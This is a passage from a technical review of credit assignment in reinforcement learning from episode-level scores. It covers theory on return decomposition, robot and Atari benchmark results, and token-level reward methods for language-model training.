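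In the A and B example, suppose a fraction q of the stored episodes skip B. The agent will prefer skipping B only if the model overrates skipping by more than 1 compared with taking B, which requires a mean squared error of at least q(1 − q). If half the episodes skip B, any error below 0.25 guarantees that the agent takes B. If only one in a million does, an error of about 0.000001 can be enough to lose the whole return.

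For a given set of data that covers everything the agent might do, a low enough error therefore guarantees low regret, as Fluri and colleagues also prove. But the rarer the important episodes are, the lower the error has to be, and the designer usually doesn't know how rare they are. Fluri and colleagues show that the problem can persist when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, as is common for language models.

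### When one score per episode is enough

The positive results get around the problem by assuming that the data cover the relevant behaviour, or by making the agent explore until they do. Jia and colleagues analyse return decomposition by least squares from a fixed set of episodes. Let C be the largest factor by which the new policy visits any state-action pair more often than the policy that produced the data. For episodes of H steps with total rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

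| Ĵ(π) − J(π) | ≤ constant · H^(3/2) · √( C · log(M/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of episodes and M is the number of reward functions the model can choose from. The left side is the error in the learned estimate of the new policy's return.

C compares single steps, not whole trajectories. Suppose the recorded agent chose between two actions by a coin flip at each of 20 steps, and the state shows only the step number. A new policy that always chooses the first action takes each of its steps twice as often as the recorded agent did, so C = 2. But it produces its trajectory 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often, so a bound based on whole trajectories would be useless here.

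Single steps are enough even though errors at different steps can cancel in the total. Jia and colleagues explain this with the Markov property, which means that the future depends on the past only through the current state. If many different episodes pass through a state, their beginnings combine with many different endings. The totals can all be nearly right only if the error accumulated before that state is nearly the same in every episode and the error after it cancels that amount. Harmless shaping has the same pattern. If no episode skips B, C is infinite for a policy that skips it, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

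Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is no harder, statistically, than learning from scored steps, apart from factors polynomial in H. Those factors can be large, since the number of episodes has to grow with H³ to keep their error bound constant, and H³ is a billion for the robot's 1,000 steps. They leave open whether a better proof could reduce this growth. The theorem assumes that the true return is a sum of step rewards and that the model can represent those rewards exactly.

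A frozen reward model needs data that cover every policy the agent might choose. Jia and colleagues describe a method called pessimism, which needs the data to cover only the best policy. It fits a separate, cautious reward for each candidate policy. For example, A followed by B has a return of 1 under every reward that fits the data exactly, but A followed by a skip could have almost any return. A pessimistic agent assumes that skipping gives the lowest possible return, so it takes B.

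Another popular method estimates the value of each step by running the policy onwards from it, then uses that value as the step's reward. If that value is an advantage, the best policy stays the same, because the expected advantages relative to a fixed policy add up over an episode to the new policy's return minus the fixed policy's return. Q-values can lead the agent to a worse policy because they count future rewards repeatedly. Suppose action X gives a reward of 1 immediately and then nothing, while Y gives nothing and then 0.8 at the next step. The Q-values add up to 1 along X's path and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 along Y's, so the agent chooses Y, even though its return is lower.

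An agent that gathers its own data can fill gaps in that data by exploring. One of the algorithms from Efroni and colleagues adds a bonus for policies whose returns are still uncertain. If the agent has only seen episodes of A followed by B, it can learn the sum of the two rewards but not the reward for A alone. The bonus for separating A from B therefore stays large until the agent tries it. This algorithm needs too much computation for large problems. A version that needs less draws its rewards at random from the plausible range, and its bound on the total shortfall grows with the square of the number of states. Both versions assume finite states and actions and a score that is the sum of the step rewards.

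*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends this to large or infinite state spaces. Its algorithm chooses the most optimistic pair of reward and value functions that still fits the scores. It then runs the resulting policy for the first h steps of an episode and a fixed reference policy for the rest, once for each h. This breaks up sequences such as A followed by B, where the two would otherwise always occur together. The number of episodes needed grows with H³, with the inverse square of the permitted shortfall, and with a measure of how hard it is to cover the environment with any single set of data.

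Chen and colleagues prove that the two functions have to be chosen together. If the algorithm fits the reward first and then explores using that fit, it can get trapped in a region where new episodes contain no useful information, and no number of episodes is enough. The agent that kept skipping B because its buffer had lost the older episodes is a simple example. Return decomposition with PPO also fits the reward first, and it explores only through the randomness of its policy, so their guarantee doesn't cover it.

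Without good coverage, an episode's total reward can be far less informative than step rewards. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step problems in which the reward depends on d unknown parameters. The number of episodes needed grows with d² if the agent sees a reward after each step, but exponentially with d if it sees only the total, even though it knows the environment's transition dynamics from the start.

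*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a smaller gap for chains of reasoning, where the learner has to find out which of n steps went wrong. It estimates that learning from outcomes takes about n/ln n times as many examples as learning from labelled steps. The estimated factor is 6.7 for 20 steps, which matches the paper's measurement, and 21.7 for 100 steps. A gap of this size is compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues, who allow for a polynomial factor, but it could determine whether a project can rely on outcomes alone.

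### Scores that are not sums

A single wrong step can invalidate a mathematical proof. Suppose a proof has ten steps and scores 1 if all ten are correct and 0 otherwise. One policy always gets nine steps right and one wrong. Another gets all ten right half the time and all ten wrong otherwise. The first policy always scores 0, while the second averages 0.5. But if a reward model gives every correct step the same positive reward r and every wrong step 0, the first policy receives 9r per proof and the second averages only 5r.

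If the model predicts each step's reward from that step alone, the residual stays large however much data it is trained on, because no sum of such rewards equals the score. The correction is therefore essential in this case.

Chatterji and colleagues prove that an agent can learn from good-or-bad labels on whole trajectories, a kind of score that isn't a sum of step rewards. The probability of a good label is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of the trajectory's features, and the agent knows the features but not the weights. In finite environments, its average shortfall per episode still goes to zero. The bound on this shortfall can grow exponentially with the size of the weights, because a label that is almost certain in advance carries little information. To make the computation efficient, they also assume that the features are sums over steps and that the agent can explore all of them.

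Even then, the best policy may depend on the past. Suppose the running total before the last step is −2. The agent has a 12% chance of a good label if it stops there, and a 26% chance if it takes a gamble that adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. If the total is +2, the chance is 88% if it stops and 74% if it gambles. The agent has to remember the total to choose the better option.

A reward model that uses the whole history can represent any score that depends only on the recorded trajectory. In the extreme case, it gives zero reward to every step except the last, which receives the full score. This decomposition is exact and causal, but the agent still gets only a single score at the end.

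Rewards based on changes in a forecast are more useful. If each of the ten steps is correct with probability 0.9, the chance of a complete proof is about 35% at the start. A mistake at step 1 lowers the forecast to zero, so that step's reward is about −0.35. A mistake at step 10, after nine correct steps, gets a reward of −0.9. If steps 3 and 7 are both wrong, step 3 gets the whole penalty and step 7 gets none, because the proof had already failed. This matches the score, but the agent learns nothing from that episode about the mistake at step 7. A later section covers rules that base credit on the worst step.

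The extra flexibility also requires more data. Ren and colleagues warn that if the score has no structure at all, the agent may have to try every possible trajectory. Jia and colleagues' bound weakens for a similar reason. It applies to a model that uses the whole history only if the history is treated as the state, and C then compares whole trajectories. In the 20-step example, C rises from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for language models, whose state normally contains all the text so far.

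Han and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by assuming what they call past-invariance. If one continuation scores higher than another after one past, it must score higher after every possible past. This holds when the score is a sum over steps, but not in the ten-step proof example, where every continuation scores zero after a mistake. Han and colleagues' proof that the policy keeps improving doesn't apply to that example.

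No reward model can recover information missing from the record. Zhang proves that a text history, an action and an outcome may not determine whether the action helped or hurt. Suppose a language-model agent uses a server that is in hidden state 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent happens to choose the action whose number matches the state every time, and every episode succeeds. In one possible world, action 1 always works and action 0 works only in state 0. In another, action 0 always works and action 1 works only in state 1. The records are identical in both worlds, but choosing action 1 instead of action 0 raises the chance of success from 50% to 100% in the first world and lowers it from 100% to 50% in the second.

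Zhang also proves that a direct experiment can give an unbiased estimate of an action's effect on the return. The experimenter restores the same state before trying each of two actions, continues each episode under the same rules, and averages the difference in return. The estimate applies to the action's effect under those rules. If the agent uses tools, the experimenter has to restore the server's state as well as the text.

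## Experiments in simulated control tasks

The proofs establish which errors are possible, but not how often they ruin training. Researchers usually test this on simulated tasks whose step rewards they know. They hide those rewards from the agent and reveal only the sum at the end of each episode. Because they keep the hidden rewards, they can measure the agent's true return throughout training and compare it with the returns of two other agents, one that learns directly from the sum and one that receives the original reward at every step.

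### The hidden-reward benchmark

Most of these tests use MuJoCo, the physics simulator that runs Walker2D. Its other standard robots include the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, the snake-like Swimmer and the Humanoid. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps. The experiments keep the bonus for staying upright, which the running example removes. In Walker2D and Hopper, this bonus is 1 point per step, so a robot that stands still for a full episode scores about 1,000.

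The hidden score is always a sum of step rewards, each of which depends only on the robot's current state and action. An exact decomposition therefore exists, and a reward model can represent it without any memory of earlier steps. Ren and colleagues state this assumption and give examples of scores that fit it, including the distance a robot runs and the number of products made in a given time. The benchmark doesn't cover scores like that of the ten-step proof, which a single mistake reduces to zero. Tang and colleagues leave such cases to future research, including scores that depend only on the best moment of an episode.

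The benchmark also treats the hidden sum as the true objective. A robot that covers distance by lunging counts as a success, so these experiments can't detect a specification error. An agent that optimizes the wrong rewards will have a low hidden return, so the experiments can reveal misplaced credit. But a flat curve of hidden returns looks the same whether the agent is collecting more and more of the wrong rewards or has learned nothing. Researchers would have to plot the learned return as well to tell these cases apart.

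### Five robots with one score per episode

Liu and colleagues trained PPO agents on five tasks for 5 million steps each, with five random seeds. In Humanoid-Standup, the robot starts on the ground and has to get up.

| Task | PPO on the single score | Cross-entropy method | PPO with the Transformer's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 437 | 97 | 1,462 |
| Walker2D | 266 | 205 | 3,217 |
| Humanoid | 516 | 426 | 2,209 |
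| Humanoid-Standup | 44,673 | about 96,000 | 82,579 |
| Swimmer | 6 | 17 | 135 |

The Transformer's rewards multiplied PPO's score by 12 on Walker2D and by more than 20 on Swimmer. In most runs that used only the episode's final score, the agent stopped improving almost immediately, and giving its policy an LSTM memory didn't solve the problem. On Hopper and Walker2D, these agents scored less than a robot that stood still.

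Some of the improved scores don't indicate good walking. Hopper's 1,462 is not far above the score for standing still. The Humanoid gets 5 points per step for staying upright, so its 2,209 is less than half of what it would get from that bonus alone over a full episode. Liu and colleagues report that, with the right settings, their method can match PPO trained on the original rewards on Hopper, Humanoid and Swimmer, but their table doesn't include scores for PPO trained that way.

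Liu and colleagues also write that their method outperforms the cross-entropy method, but the cross-entropy method scored higher on Humanoid-Standup. It does no credit assignment. It tries many random settings of the policy's parameters, keeps the ones that score best, and draws the next batch from around those. Its higher score shows that a single score per episode is sometimes enough to learn from without credit assignment. However, Liu and colleagues took the cross-entropy scores from an earlier paper, so the two methods may not have run under identical conditions.

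### How much the Transformer contributes

Liu and colleagues compared the Transformer with an LSTM and a feed-forward network on Walker2D. All three reward models beat PPO trained on only the episode's final score, and the Transformer did best.

This comparison gives the most direct evidence that the Transformer itself helps, but only as learning curves, without final scores. The networks also differ in more than attention, since the Transformer has a gate for each step, while the LSTM and the feed-forward network average their internal outputs in a pooling layer.

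It is also unclear why the Transformer performs best, because predicting the hidden rewards doesn't require memory. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to train than an LSTM, but that wouldn't explain its lead over the feed-forward network, which can represent the hidden rewards and is usually easy to train.

Ren and colleagues got strong results with their much simpler two-layer feed-forward network. They ran each method 30 times on MuJoCo tasks. They trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses a large store of past steps, whereas PPO learns only from recent episodes.

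Transformer return decomposition generally learned faster and produced better final policies than RUDDER and Gangwani and colleagues' method of dividing the score equally among steps. It also outperformed a method that imitates the agent's own best episodes and another that adjusts an extra reward according to its effect on the score. In most tasks, the variance penalty, which smooths the rewards, contributed to these results.

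Ren and colleagues also varied K, the number of steps sampled from each episode, from 1 to 128 while keeping 256 steps in each training batch. Relatively large samples generally did better, but raising K above the default of 64 clearly helped only on HalfCheetah, whose episodes are the longest on average because they never end early. To check whether the SAC settings explained their method's lead over equal shares, they ran equal shares with the original paper's settings and with their own. Neither version did better overall.

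Ren and colleagues didn't test the Transformer of Liu and colleagues, so these results don't show that the feed-forward network is better. The scores in the two papers aren't comparable, because SAC learns more from each episode than PPO and can make up for a worse reward model.

Tang and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by using SAC with every reward model. They tested the models on four MuJoCo robots and four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another simulated benchmark, for 1 million steps each. Each bag of steps received a separate score. Their Transformer did best throughout when bags had a fixed length, from 5 steps to a whole episode. The next table gives average scores from three runs with bags of varying length, from 100 to 500 steps.

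| Robot | SAC on the bag scores | Equal shares | Randomized decomposition (Ren and colleagues) | Transformer (Tang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −115 | 215 | 2,601 | 4,898 |
| Hopper | 360 | 3,016 | 3,090 | 3,448 |
| HalfCheetah | −116 | 5,944 | 8,591 | 10,881 |
| Walker2D | 251 | 3,398 | 4,221 | 4,979 |

The Transformer's lead is large on Ant and modest on Hopper. Attention may not be the reason, because the model also learns to predict the robot's next state, and Tang and colleagues' ablation suggests that this helps. They also train the model on 10,000 recorded steps before the policy starts learning.

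In another test, the bags could overlap or leave gaps of up to 40 steps. Randomized decomposition then scored 331 on Walker2D, compared with 4,179 for equal shares and 5,202 for the Transformer. Tang and colleagues attribute the low score to a shortage of training examples for the reward model. They conclude that a policy can still learn from rough rewards but can be badly harmed by wrong ones.

The competing methods did worse as the bags grew longer. Du and colleagues proved that the number of segments doesn't affect the best achievable performance when the score is a sum, but practical methods can fall well short of that best.

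Tang and colleagues' rewards can depend on later steps, which can harm learning even with SAC. In the two-action example, a critic trained on r̂₀ = a₁ and r̂₁ = 0 would value both choices of a₁ equally. The high scores indicate that the Transformer didn't learn such a harmful split on these tasks, although its loss doesn't rule one out.

### Small tasks with long delays

Arjona-Medina and colleagues built three small tasks to expose the weaknesses of other learning methods. They counted the episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best possible expected return, and took the median over 100 trials.

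In Grid World, a time bomb sits on a 31-by-31 grid. An agent that visits the bomb has a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode. Each step towards the bomb brings a small penalty, and each step away from it brings a small reward. The agent has to learn that the delayed reward is worth more than the immediate ones.

In The Choice, the agent picks one of two branches of a tree, and chance determines the rest of its path. Every position on the path adds to the final score, so chance obscures the effect of the only decision that matters. RUDDER learned both tasks faster than all competing methods at every delay tested. Its advantage over Q(λ), a form of Q-learning that passes rewards back over several steps at once, grew exponentially with the delay.

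Trace-Back tests the claim that potential-based shaping can be slow when rewards are delayed. The agent makes 20 moves on a 15-by-15 grid, but only the first two affect its reward. If it goes up and then right, it loses 50 immediately and gains 150 at the end, for a total of 100. Any other start earns 50 after the second move and nothing later. From the third move on, the agent's moves are random regardless of the actions it chooses.

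RUDDER again learned exponentially faster than its competitors, which included the original form of shaping, look-ahead advice and look-back advice. Each form of shaping used three potentials, all derived from the redistributed rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how RUDDER compares with hand-designed potentials. It mainly tests whether information from the redistributed rewards works better as an addition to the original reward or as a substitute for it.

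The shaped learners had to pass the final 150 back through 18 random moves. A Monte Carlo learner, which credits each action with the whole return that follows it, wouldn't have to do this, and the random moves would add no noise because they don't affect the return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues left the Monte Carlo learner out of Trace-Back because it doesn't pass information back from step to step. The experiment shows that RUDDER avoids a weakness of temporal-difference learning, but not that return decomposition is the only way to avoid it.

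In a recent test on a similar small task, RUDDER was slower than the method proposed in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*. The task has a watch repairer make one decision at the start, which determines the return 50 steps later. The proposed method counts how often each part of the state changes after each action and uses a statistical test to identify the parts that the action controls. It then averages the returns that follow each decision affecting those parts.

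Over 20 runs, this method needed an average of 1,532 episodes to reach about 95% correct decisions, while RUDDER needed 3,327. One run took 7,757 episodes, so the other 19 averaged about 1,205. All 19 were faster than RUDDER's fastest run, which took 1,603. In every run, the method correctly identified which parts of the state the action controlled.

These results depend on having a short list of state variables that the agent can fully observe. On the walking robot, every reading changes at almost every step regardless of the torques, so the same test would detect nothing. RUDDER doesn't need such a list, which makes it slower here but more widely applicable.

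### Atari games

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also compared PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games. They ran three seeds per game, each for 200 million frames. Both versions used the same exploration strategy and the same settings, which had been tuned for plain PPO.

RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 games and plain PPO on 23. Measured by average score during training, RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and plain PPO on 20. If the two methods were equally good, RUDDER would still lead on at least 29 games about a quarter of the time and on at least 32 about 6% of the time, so the counts alone are weak evidence of a general advantage.

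The improvement was greatest in games with long delays before the reward. The team highlights considerable gains in Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, where a high score depends mainly on learning from delayed rewards. In Bowling, where the points arrive at the end of the episode, RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steer the ball into the pins.

Ren and colleagues applied the hidden-reward design to four Atari games, with five runs per method. Episodes can be far longer than in MuJoCo, and a game of Pong can exceed 20,000 steps. Their method, here using samples of 32 steps, did best on three games. Equal shares did better on Road Runner. They suggest this may be because equal shares doesn't need a reward network that can interpret images.

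### Learning the rewards from recordings

Unlike the methods so far, which update their rewards while the agent learns, ARES learns its rewards once from recorded episodes and then leaves them fixed. Holmes and Chi tested it on three simple tasks with one learning algorithm each and on five MuJoCo robots with both SAC and PPO, for a total of 13 combinations. For each task, they prepared ten small datasets from an agent acting at random and ten larger ones from an agent that started badly and gradually became an expert.

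With the larger datasets, ARES did well in ten of the 13 combinations, and the agents came fairly close to those trained on the original rewards. It did poorly on HalfCheetah with both algorithms and on Swimmer with PPO. With random data, its rewards were better than the single score in seven combinations, about as good in four and worse in two.

The results with random data are more impressive, because a robot acting at random provides no examples of good walking. The larger datasets may provide help beyond their episode scores. The agents that recorded them became experts, but in almost all of these tasks, agents trained only on episode scores made little or no progress even after a million steps. The recording agents had therefore probably learned from the step rewards that the benchmark is supposed to hide.

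ARES may have done poorly on the random HalfCheetah dataset because it had only two episode scores to learn from. Holmes and Chi recorded 2,000 steps for HalfCheetah, whose episodes always run for 1,000 steps. Swimmer's episodes are the same length, and they recorded 20,000 steps for it to get more than two episodes. But ARES also did poorly on HalfCheetah with 5 million recorded steps.

In CliffWalking, one of the simple tasks, learned rewards can recreate the problem of the circling bicycle. The task is a grid on which the agent loses points for every move, and Holmes and Chi added a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. A reward model may wrongly give some of that reward to a square on the way. The agent can then move in and out of that square forever without reaching the goal. Holmes and Chi found that LSTM-based shaping methods had this problem.

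The experiments compared ARES with an imitation-learning method and a method designed for less extreme delays, but not with the Transformer of Liu and colleagues or with randomized decomposition, so they can't show whether ARES is better than earlier forms of return decomposition.

### Agreement with the hidden rewards

Since the researchers know the hidden rewards, they can check directly how well a model has recovered them, but few report the result as a number. Ren and colleagues sampled 1,000 steps from the first million steps of training and plotted the learned reward for each against the distance the robot moved. They describe the correlation as high but give no coefficient.

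Even a high correlation coefficient could be misleading, because the sample mixes steps from good and bad episodes. Suppose half the steps come from slow episodes that average one centimetre per step and half from fast episodes that average five, with a standard deviation of one centimetre within each episode. If a model gave every step its episode's average as a reward, its rewards would have a correlation of about 0.89 with the true distances but would not distinguish a good step from a bad one in the same episode.

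Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing predicted and true rewards within one 1,000-step episode of Hopper, with a score for every 100 steps. The predicted rewards rose and fell with the true ones. This is better evidence of credit assignment, but it covers a single episode from an agent that had already finished training. The model had probably fitted many similar episodes by then, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the rewards are for behaviour the agent hasn't tried, where models that fit the scores exactly can still predict different rewards.

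### Rewards built from a language model's code

*Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) added outside knowledge to return decomposition. Its method, LaRe, gives the language model GPT-4o a description of the task and the meaning of each number in the state. GPT-4o then writes a program that computes several factors likely to matter for the reward. For the walking robot, these might include forward speed and motor effort.

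GPT-4o writes several candidate programs, then combines them into an improved one. LaRe runs this program on random states and returns any error messages to GPT-4o until the program works. A small neural network then learns to convert the program's factors into step rewards, using the same regression loss as ordinary return decomposition, so the episode scores determine how much each factor counts.

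The aim is to remove details of the state that are irrelevant to the reward. Qu and colleagues prove that doing so gives tighter bounds on the reward error and the agent's total shortfall than those of Efroni and colleagues. The proof assumes that the factors keep all the information needed to compute the true reward. If GPT-4o leaves some of it out, training can't restore it.

In tests on four MuJoCo tasks, including Walker2D and HalfCheetah, LaRe reportedly achieved better results than equal shares, randomized decomposition and other existing methods. On some tasks, it even outperformed an agent trained on the original step rewards, the agent Holmes and Chi call the gold standard. The original rewards are evidently not always the easiest to learn from. RUDDER's theory gives one possible reason, since rewards that already reflect an action's later effects leave the critic less to estimate.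 A learned reward therefore doesn't have to match the original rewards closely for an agent to learn well, and a close match doesn't guarantee the best result.

These benchmarks are a favourable test for a language model because the reward formulas for the standard MuJoCo robots are public, and GPT-4o's training data may include them. A new task with an unfamiliar score would better test whether it can identify the relevant factors from a description alone.

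## Experiments in language-model training

In the robot experiments, researchers could compare the learned rewards with the hidden true ones. Nobody knows the true reward for one word of a proof, so experiments with language models use a cruder test and check whether a model trained on the learned rewards gives better answers.

Training a language model poses almost the same problem of dividing a final score among steps. Each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the return is a single score for the finished answer. In mathematics or programming, a program can often check the answer and return 1 or 0. For open-ended requests, developers usually rely on a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to give the higher score to the one people preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses this score as the return. The score is a proxy for human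 preferences, so even a method that divides it perfectly among the tokens preserves all its errors.

Within a single answer, the causality condition requires nothing extra. The text so far contains the whole history, so a reward based on the history is also based on the current state, and a critic that reads the same text has the full history too. This doesn't hold for agents, because a tool call can change a file or web page that the text doesn't describe, and the same call may return something different the next time.

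### One advantage for every token

GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives every token of an answer the same advantage:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the answer's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of eight answers are correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. Each token then gets about +1.7 in a correct answer and about −0.6 in a wrong one. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbePO* that when a correct answer takes a detour and later recovers, GRPO reinforces the detour as much as the recovery.

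The shared advantage can also reduce one kind of mistake while increasing another. In *MemCalib*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and stored notes about the user, some of which should influence the answer and some of which should not. A language-model judge rated how strongly each note had influenced the answer, and its ratings matched a human's in 96.7% of 150 sampled cases. Training with GRPO reduced one error, such as ignoring useful notes, but made the opposite error worse. GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole answer, even when the answer uses one note well and another badly.

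To separate the two, Cao and colleagues remove notes from the prompt and measure how the probability of each token in the finished answer changes. They use these changes to assign credit for each kind of success or error to particular tokens. On three models, this gave the best overall results and a better balance between the two errors.

### Attention weights from a finished answer

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split the score using numbers that the reward model computes anyway. The reward model reads the finished answer and produces its score at the last position. The attention weights of that position, averaged over the heads of the last layer and rescaled to add up to 1 over the answer, determine each token's share:

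r̂ₜ = αₜ · r_C

where r_C is the score of the completed answer and αₜ is the weight on token t. A setting β mixes these shares with the original final reward, so that the total remains r_C.

These rewards don't meet the causality condition, since both αₜ and r_C depend on tokens the model hasn't yet written at step t. As with ARES, a causal mask doesn't prevent this, because the last position attends to the whole answer.

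A two-token answer shows how this can reverse the gradient. Suppose the answer scores 1 if the second token is good and 0.5 if it is mediocre. The reward model puts 10% of its attention on the second token when it is good and 50% when it is mediocre, so the token receives a reward of 0.1 or 0.25, respectively. The rewards still add up to the correct score, but reward-to-go trains the model to write the mediocre token, because most of the good token's reward went to the token before it.

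Chan and colleagues nevertheless claim that their method is equivalent to potential-based shaping. Their proof uses the potential

Φ(sₜ) = r_C · (α₀ + α₁ + … + αₜ)

whose change from one token to the next is exactly αₜ · r_C. But a potential has to be a function of the text so far, and this one needs the score and the attention weights of the finished answer. The same opening can lead to many endings, each with a different r_C and different weights. Chan and colleagues treat the finished answer as a function of the opening, which is exact only if the model always continues in the same way. Even then, a different next token would lead to a different ending and change the weights of all the earlier tokens. The change in potential would no longer equal the reward that the method pays.

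The method keeps each finished answer's total reward the same, so by the return-equivalence theorem the best policies stay the same when rewards aren't discounted. The theorem doesn't cover the direction of a PPO update based on reward-to-go, as the two-token example shows.

The method worked well in the experiments despite this gap. They compared it with PPO on the final score alone and with giving every token an equal share of that score. The table gives the average score during training, which comes from the reward model or, for the film reviews, from a sentiment classifier.

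| Task | Final score only | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-turn dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, attention shares reached plain PPO's best score in fewer than half as many steps. On summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. In dialogue, equal shares achieved 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain without any information about which tokens mattered. When Chan and colleagues forced the model to write longer reviews, plain PPO became unstable, while equal shares and attention shares stayed stable. Spreading the score equally therefore provides part of the benefit.

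An automatic judge preferred the dialogue model trained with attention shares to the plain PPO model 69% of the time. This is better evidence than the training scores because the judge was separate from the reward model used to train both models.

The attention weights, like those in *AttnSR*, don't show whether a token helped or hurt the score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest attribution methods that can detect negative contributions.

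*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests two such methods, SHAP and LIME. Both hide different sets of tokens from the reward model and fit a simple additive model to the resulting changes in score. The paper then applies a softmax to the fitted values, which makes all the shares positive again. The shares still depend on the finished answer, so the causality problem remains, although the paper repeats the claim about potential-based shaping. *SCAR* (2025) also says that attention shares have this guarantee. Its only objection to them is that attention is a heuristic measure of importance, and it uses Shapley values instead.

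On one dialogue dataset, Koo and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred each trained model to the model before reinforcement learning. The rate was 48.7% for the final score alone, 51.4% for attention, 54.0% for SHAP and 54.4% for LIME. A weighted combination of SHAP and LIME, with weights tuned over 25 short training runs, reached 56.3%. Adding attention to the combination lowered the rate to 51.0%.

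### Changes in the reward model's score

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, also use an existing reward model, but they run it on the unfinished answer. The reward for a token is the change in score when that token is added:

r̂ₜ = S(prompt, tokens up to t) − S(prompt, tokens up to t−1)

This method takes the difference between successive forecasts, as RUDDER does, but uses the reward model to make the forecasts. It needs no extra training, because the network already computes an internal vector at every position and the same output layer can turn each vector into a score.

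These rewards are causal. They add up to the score of the full answer minus the score of the prompt alone, and the model's choices can't affect the prompt's score. The last forecast is the full answer's score, so there is no remaining error to correct. Without a discount, the optimal policy therefore stays the same, and the comparison with potential-based shaping is sound here. Li and colleagues say that the rewards violate the Markov property because they depend on the previous state as well as the current one, but this makes no difference in text because the current state contains the previous one.

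The reward model may score unfinished answers inaccurately, because it was trained only on complete ones. But errors in the intermediate scores cancel in the total, so they can slow learning without changing its objective.

The table compares PPO with and without RED on question answering (Nectar) and summarisation (TL;DR). Each margin is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 ranked above those of the model before reinforcement learning, minus the percentage it ranked below them.

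| Dataset and model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, attention shares | Reward score, RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 | +2 | +39 |
| Nectar, LLaMA 3 | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 | +12.5 | +13 |
| Nectar, Qwen2.5 | 4.16 | not tested | 4.50 | +6.5 | +5 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 | +15 | +33 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA 3 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.99 | +59.5 | +57 |
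| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 | 0.62 | not tested | 1.67 | +31 | +44 |

RED raised the reward model's score in all six cases, but it clearly improved GPT-4's verdict in only three. On Nectar with LLaMA 3, the score rose by more than 1.6 points while the margin in GPT-4's verdicts barely changed. RED made the language model better at optimising the reward model's score, but whether this produced better answers depended on the reward model.

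Attention shares did worse than plain PPO in all four comparisons, the opposite of what Chan and colleagues found. Li and colleagues suggest that attention doesn't capture what the reward model rewards. The causality problem is another possible cause, but no experiment here separates the two.

Li and colleagues also tested whether RED tolerates errors by adding random noise to every token's reward and subtracting the sum of the noise from the last token's reward. RED still outperformed training on the final score alone. This is a mild test, because all the noise in a token's reward-to-go cancels except the part from earlier tokens, which that token can't affect. The noise makes the gradient less precise but doesn't bias it, unlike a reward that depends on later tokens.

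### Rewards hidden in a likelihood ratio

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, obtained step rewards by choosing a special form for the outcome score. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of an answer, and training one usually requires a label for every step. Yuan and colleagues instead train a language model π_φ so that the score of a whole answer y is

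r(y) = β · log( π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π_ref is a fixed reference model. In one version, training passes this score through a sigmoid and compares the result with a label of right or wrong. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits the score into a sum with one term per token:

r̂ₜ = β · log( π_φ(yₜ | text before t) / π_ref(yₜ | text before t) )

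This is return decomposition with a loss for yes-or-no labels. Both language models read only backwards, so the rewards are causal by construction.

The running total qₜ of these rewards is also a kind of forecast. Yuan and colleagues prove that

qₜ = β · log E_ref[ exp( r(y)/β ) | text up to t ]

where the average is over the ways the reference model might finish the answer. In this average, the reference probability of each ending cancels against the denominator of the ratio. What remains is the ratio for the text so far, multiplied by the probabilities that π_φ gives to all possible endings, which add up to 1.

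The exponential makes this forecast optimistic. qₜ approaches the average score of the possible endings as β grows and the best score as β shrinks. At β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, a partial answer that is equally likely to score 1 or 0 gets a forecast of about 0.97 instead of the average, 0.5. The identity also applies to the score that π_φ has learned, which may differ from the true outcome. An agent trained only on these rewards would therefore need the residual correction or something similar.

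Yuan and colleagues trained on 33,000 mathematics questions with eight solutions each. The usual way to label steps automatically is to finish the solution several times from each step and count the correct endings. With ten steps and eight endings per step, that takes 80 extra solutions per question. Labeling steps this way and training on them took about 39 times as much computation as learning implicit rewards from outcomes alone, yet using the implicit rewards to choose among answers gave better results. Adding the step labels to the training data did not improve the results further.

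In these tests, another model wrote up to 64 solutions to each problem, and the process reward model picked the one whose lowest step score was highest. The tests didn't use the rewards for reinforcement learning. A reward model that chooses well among finished answers can still give harmful rewards when another model is trained to maximize them.

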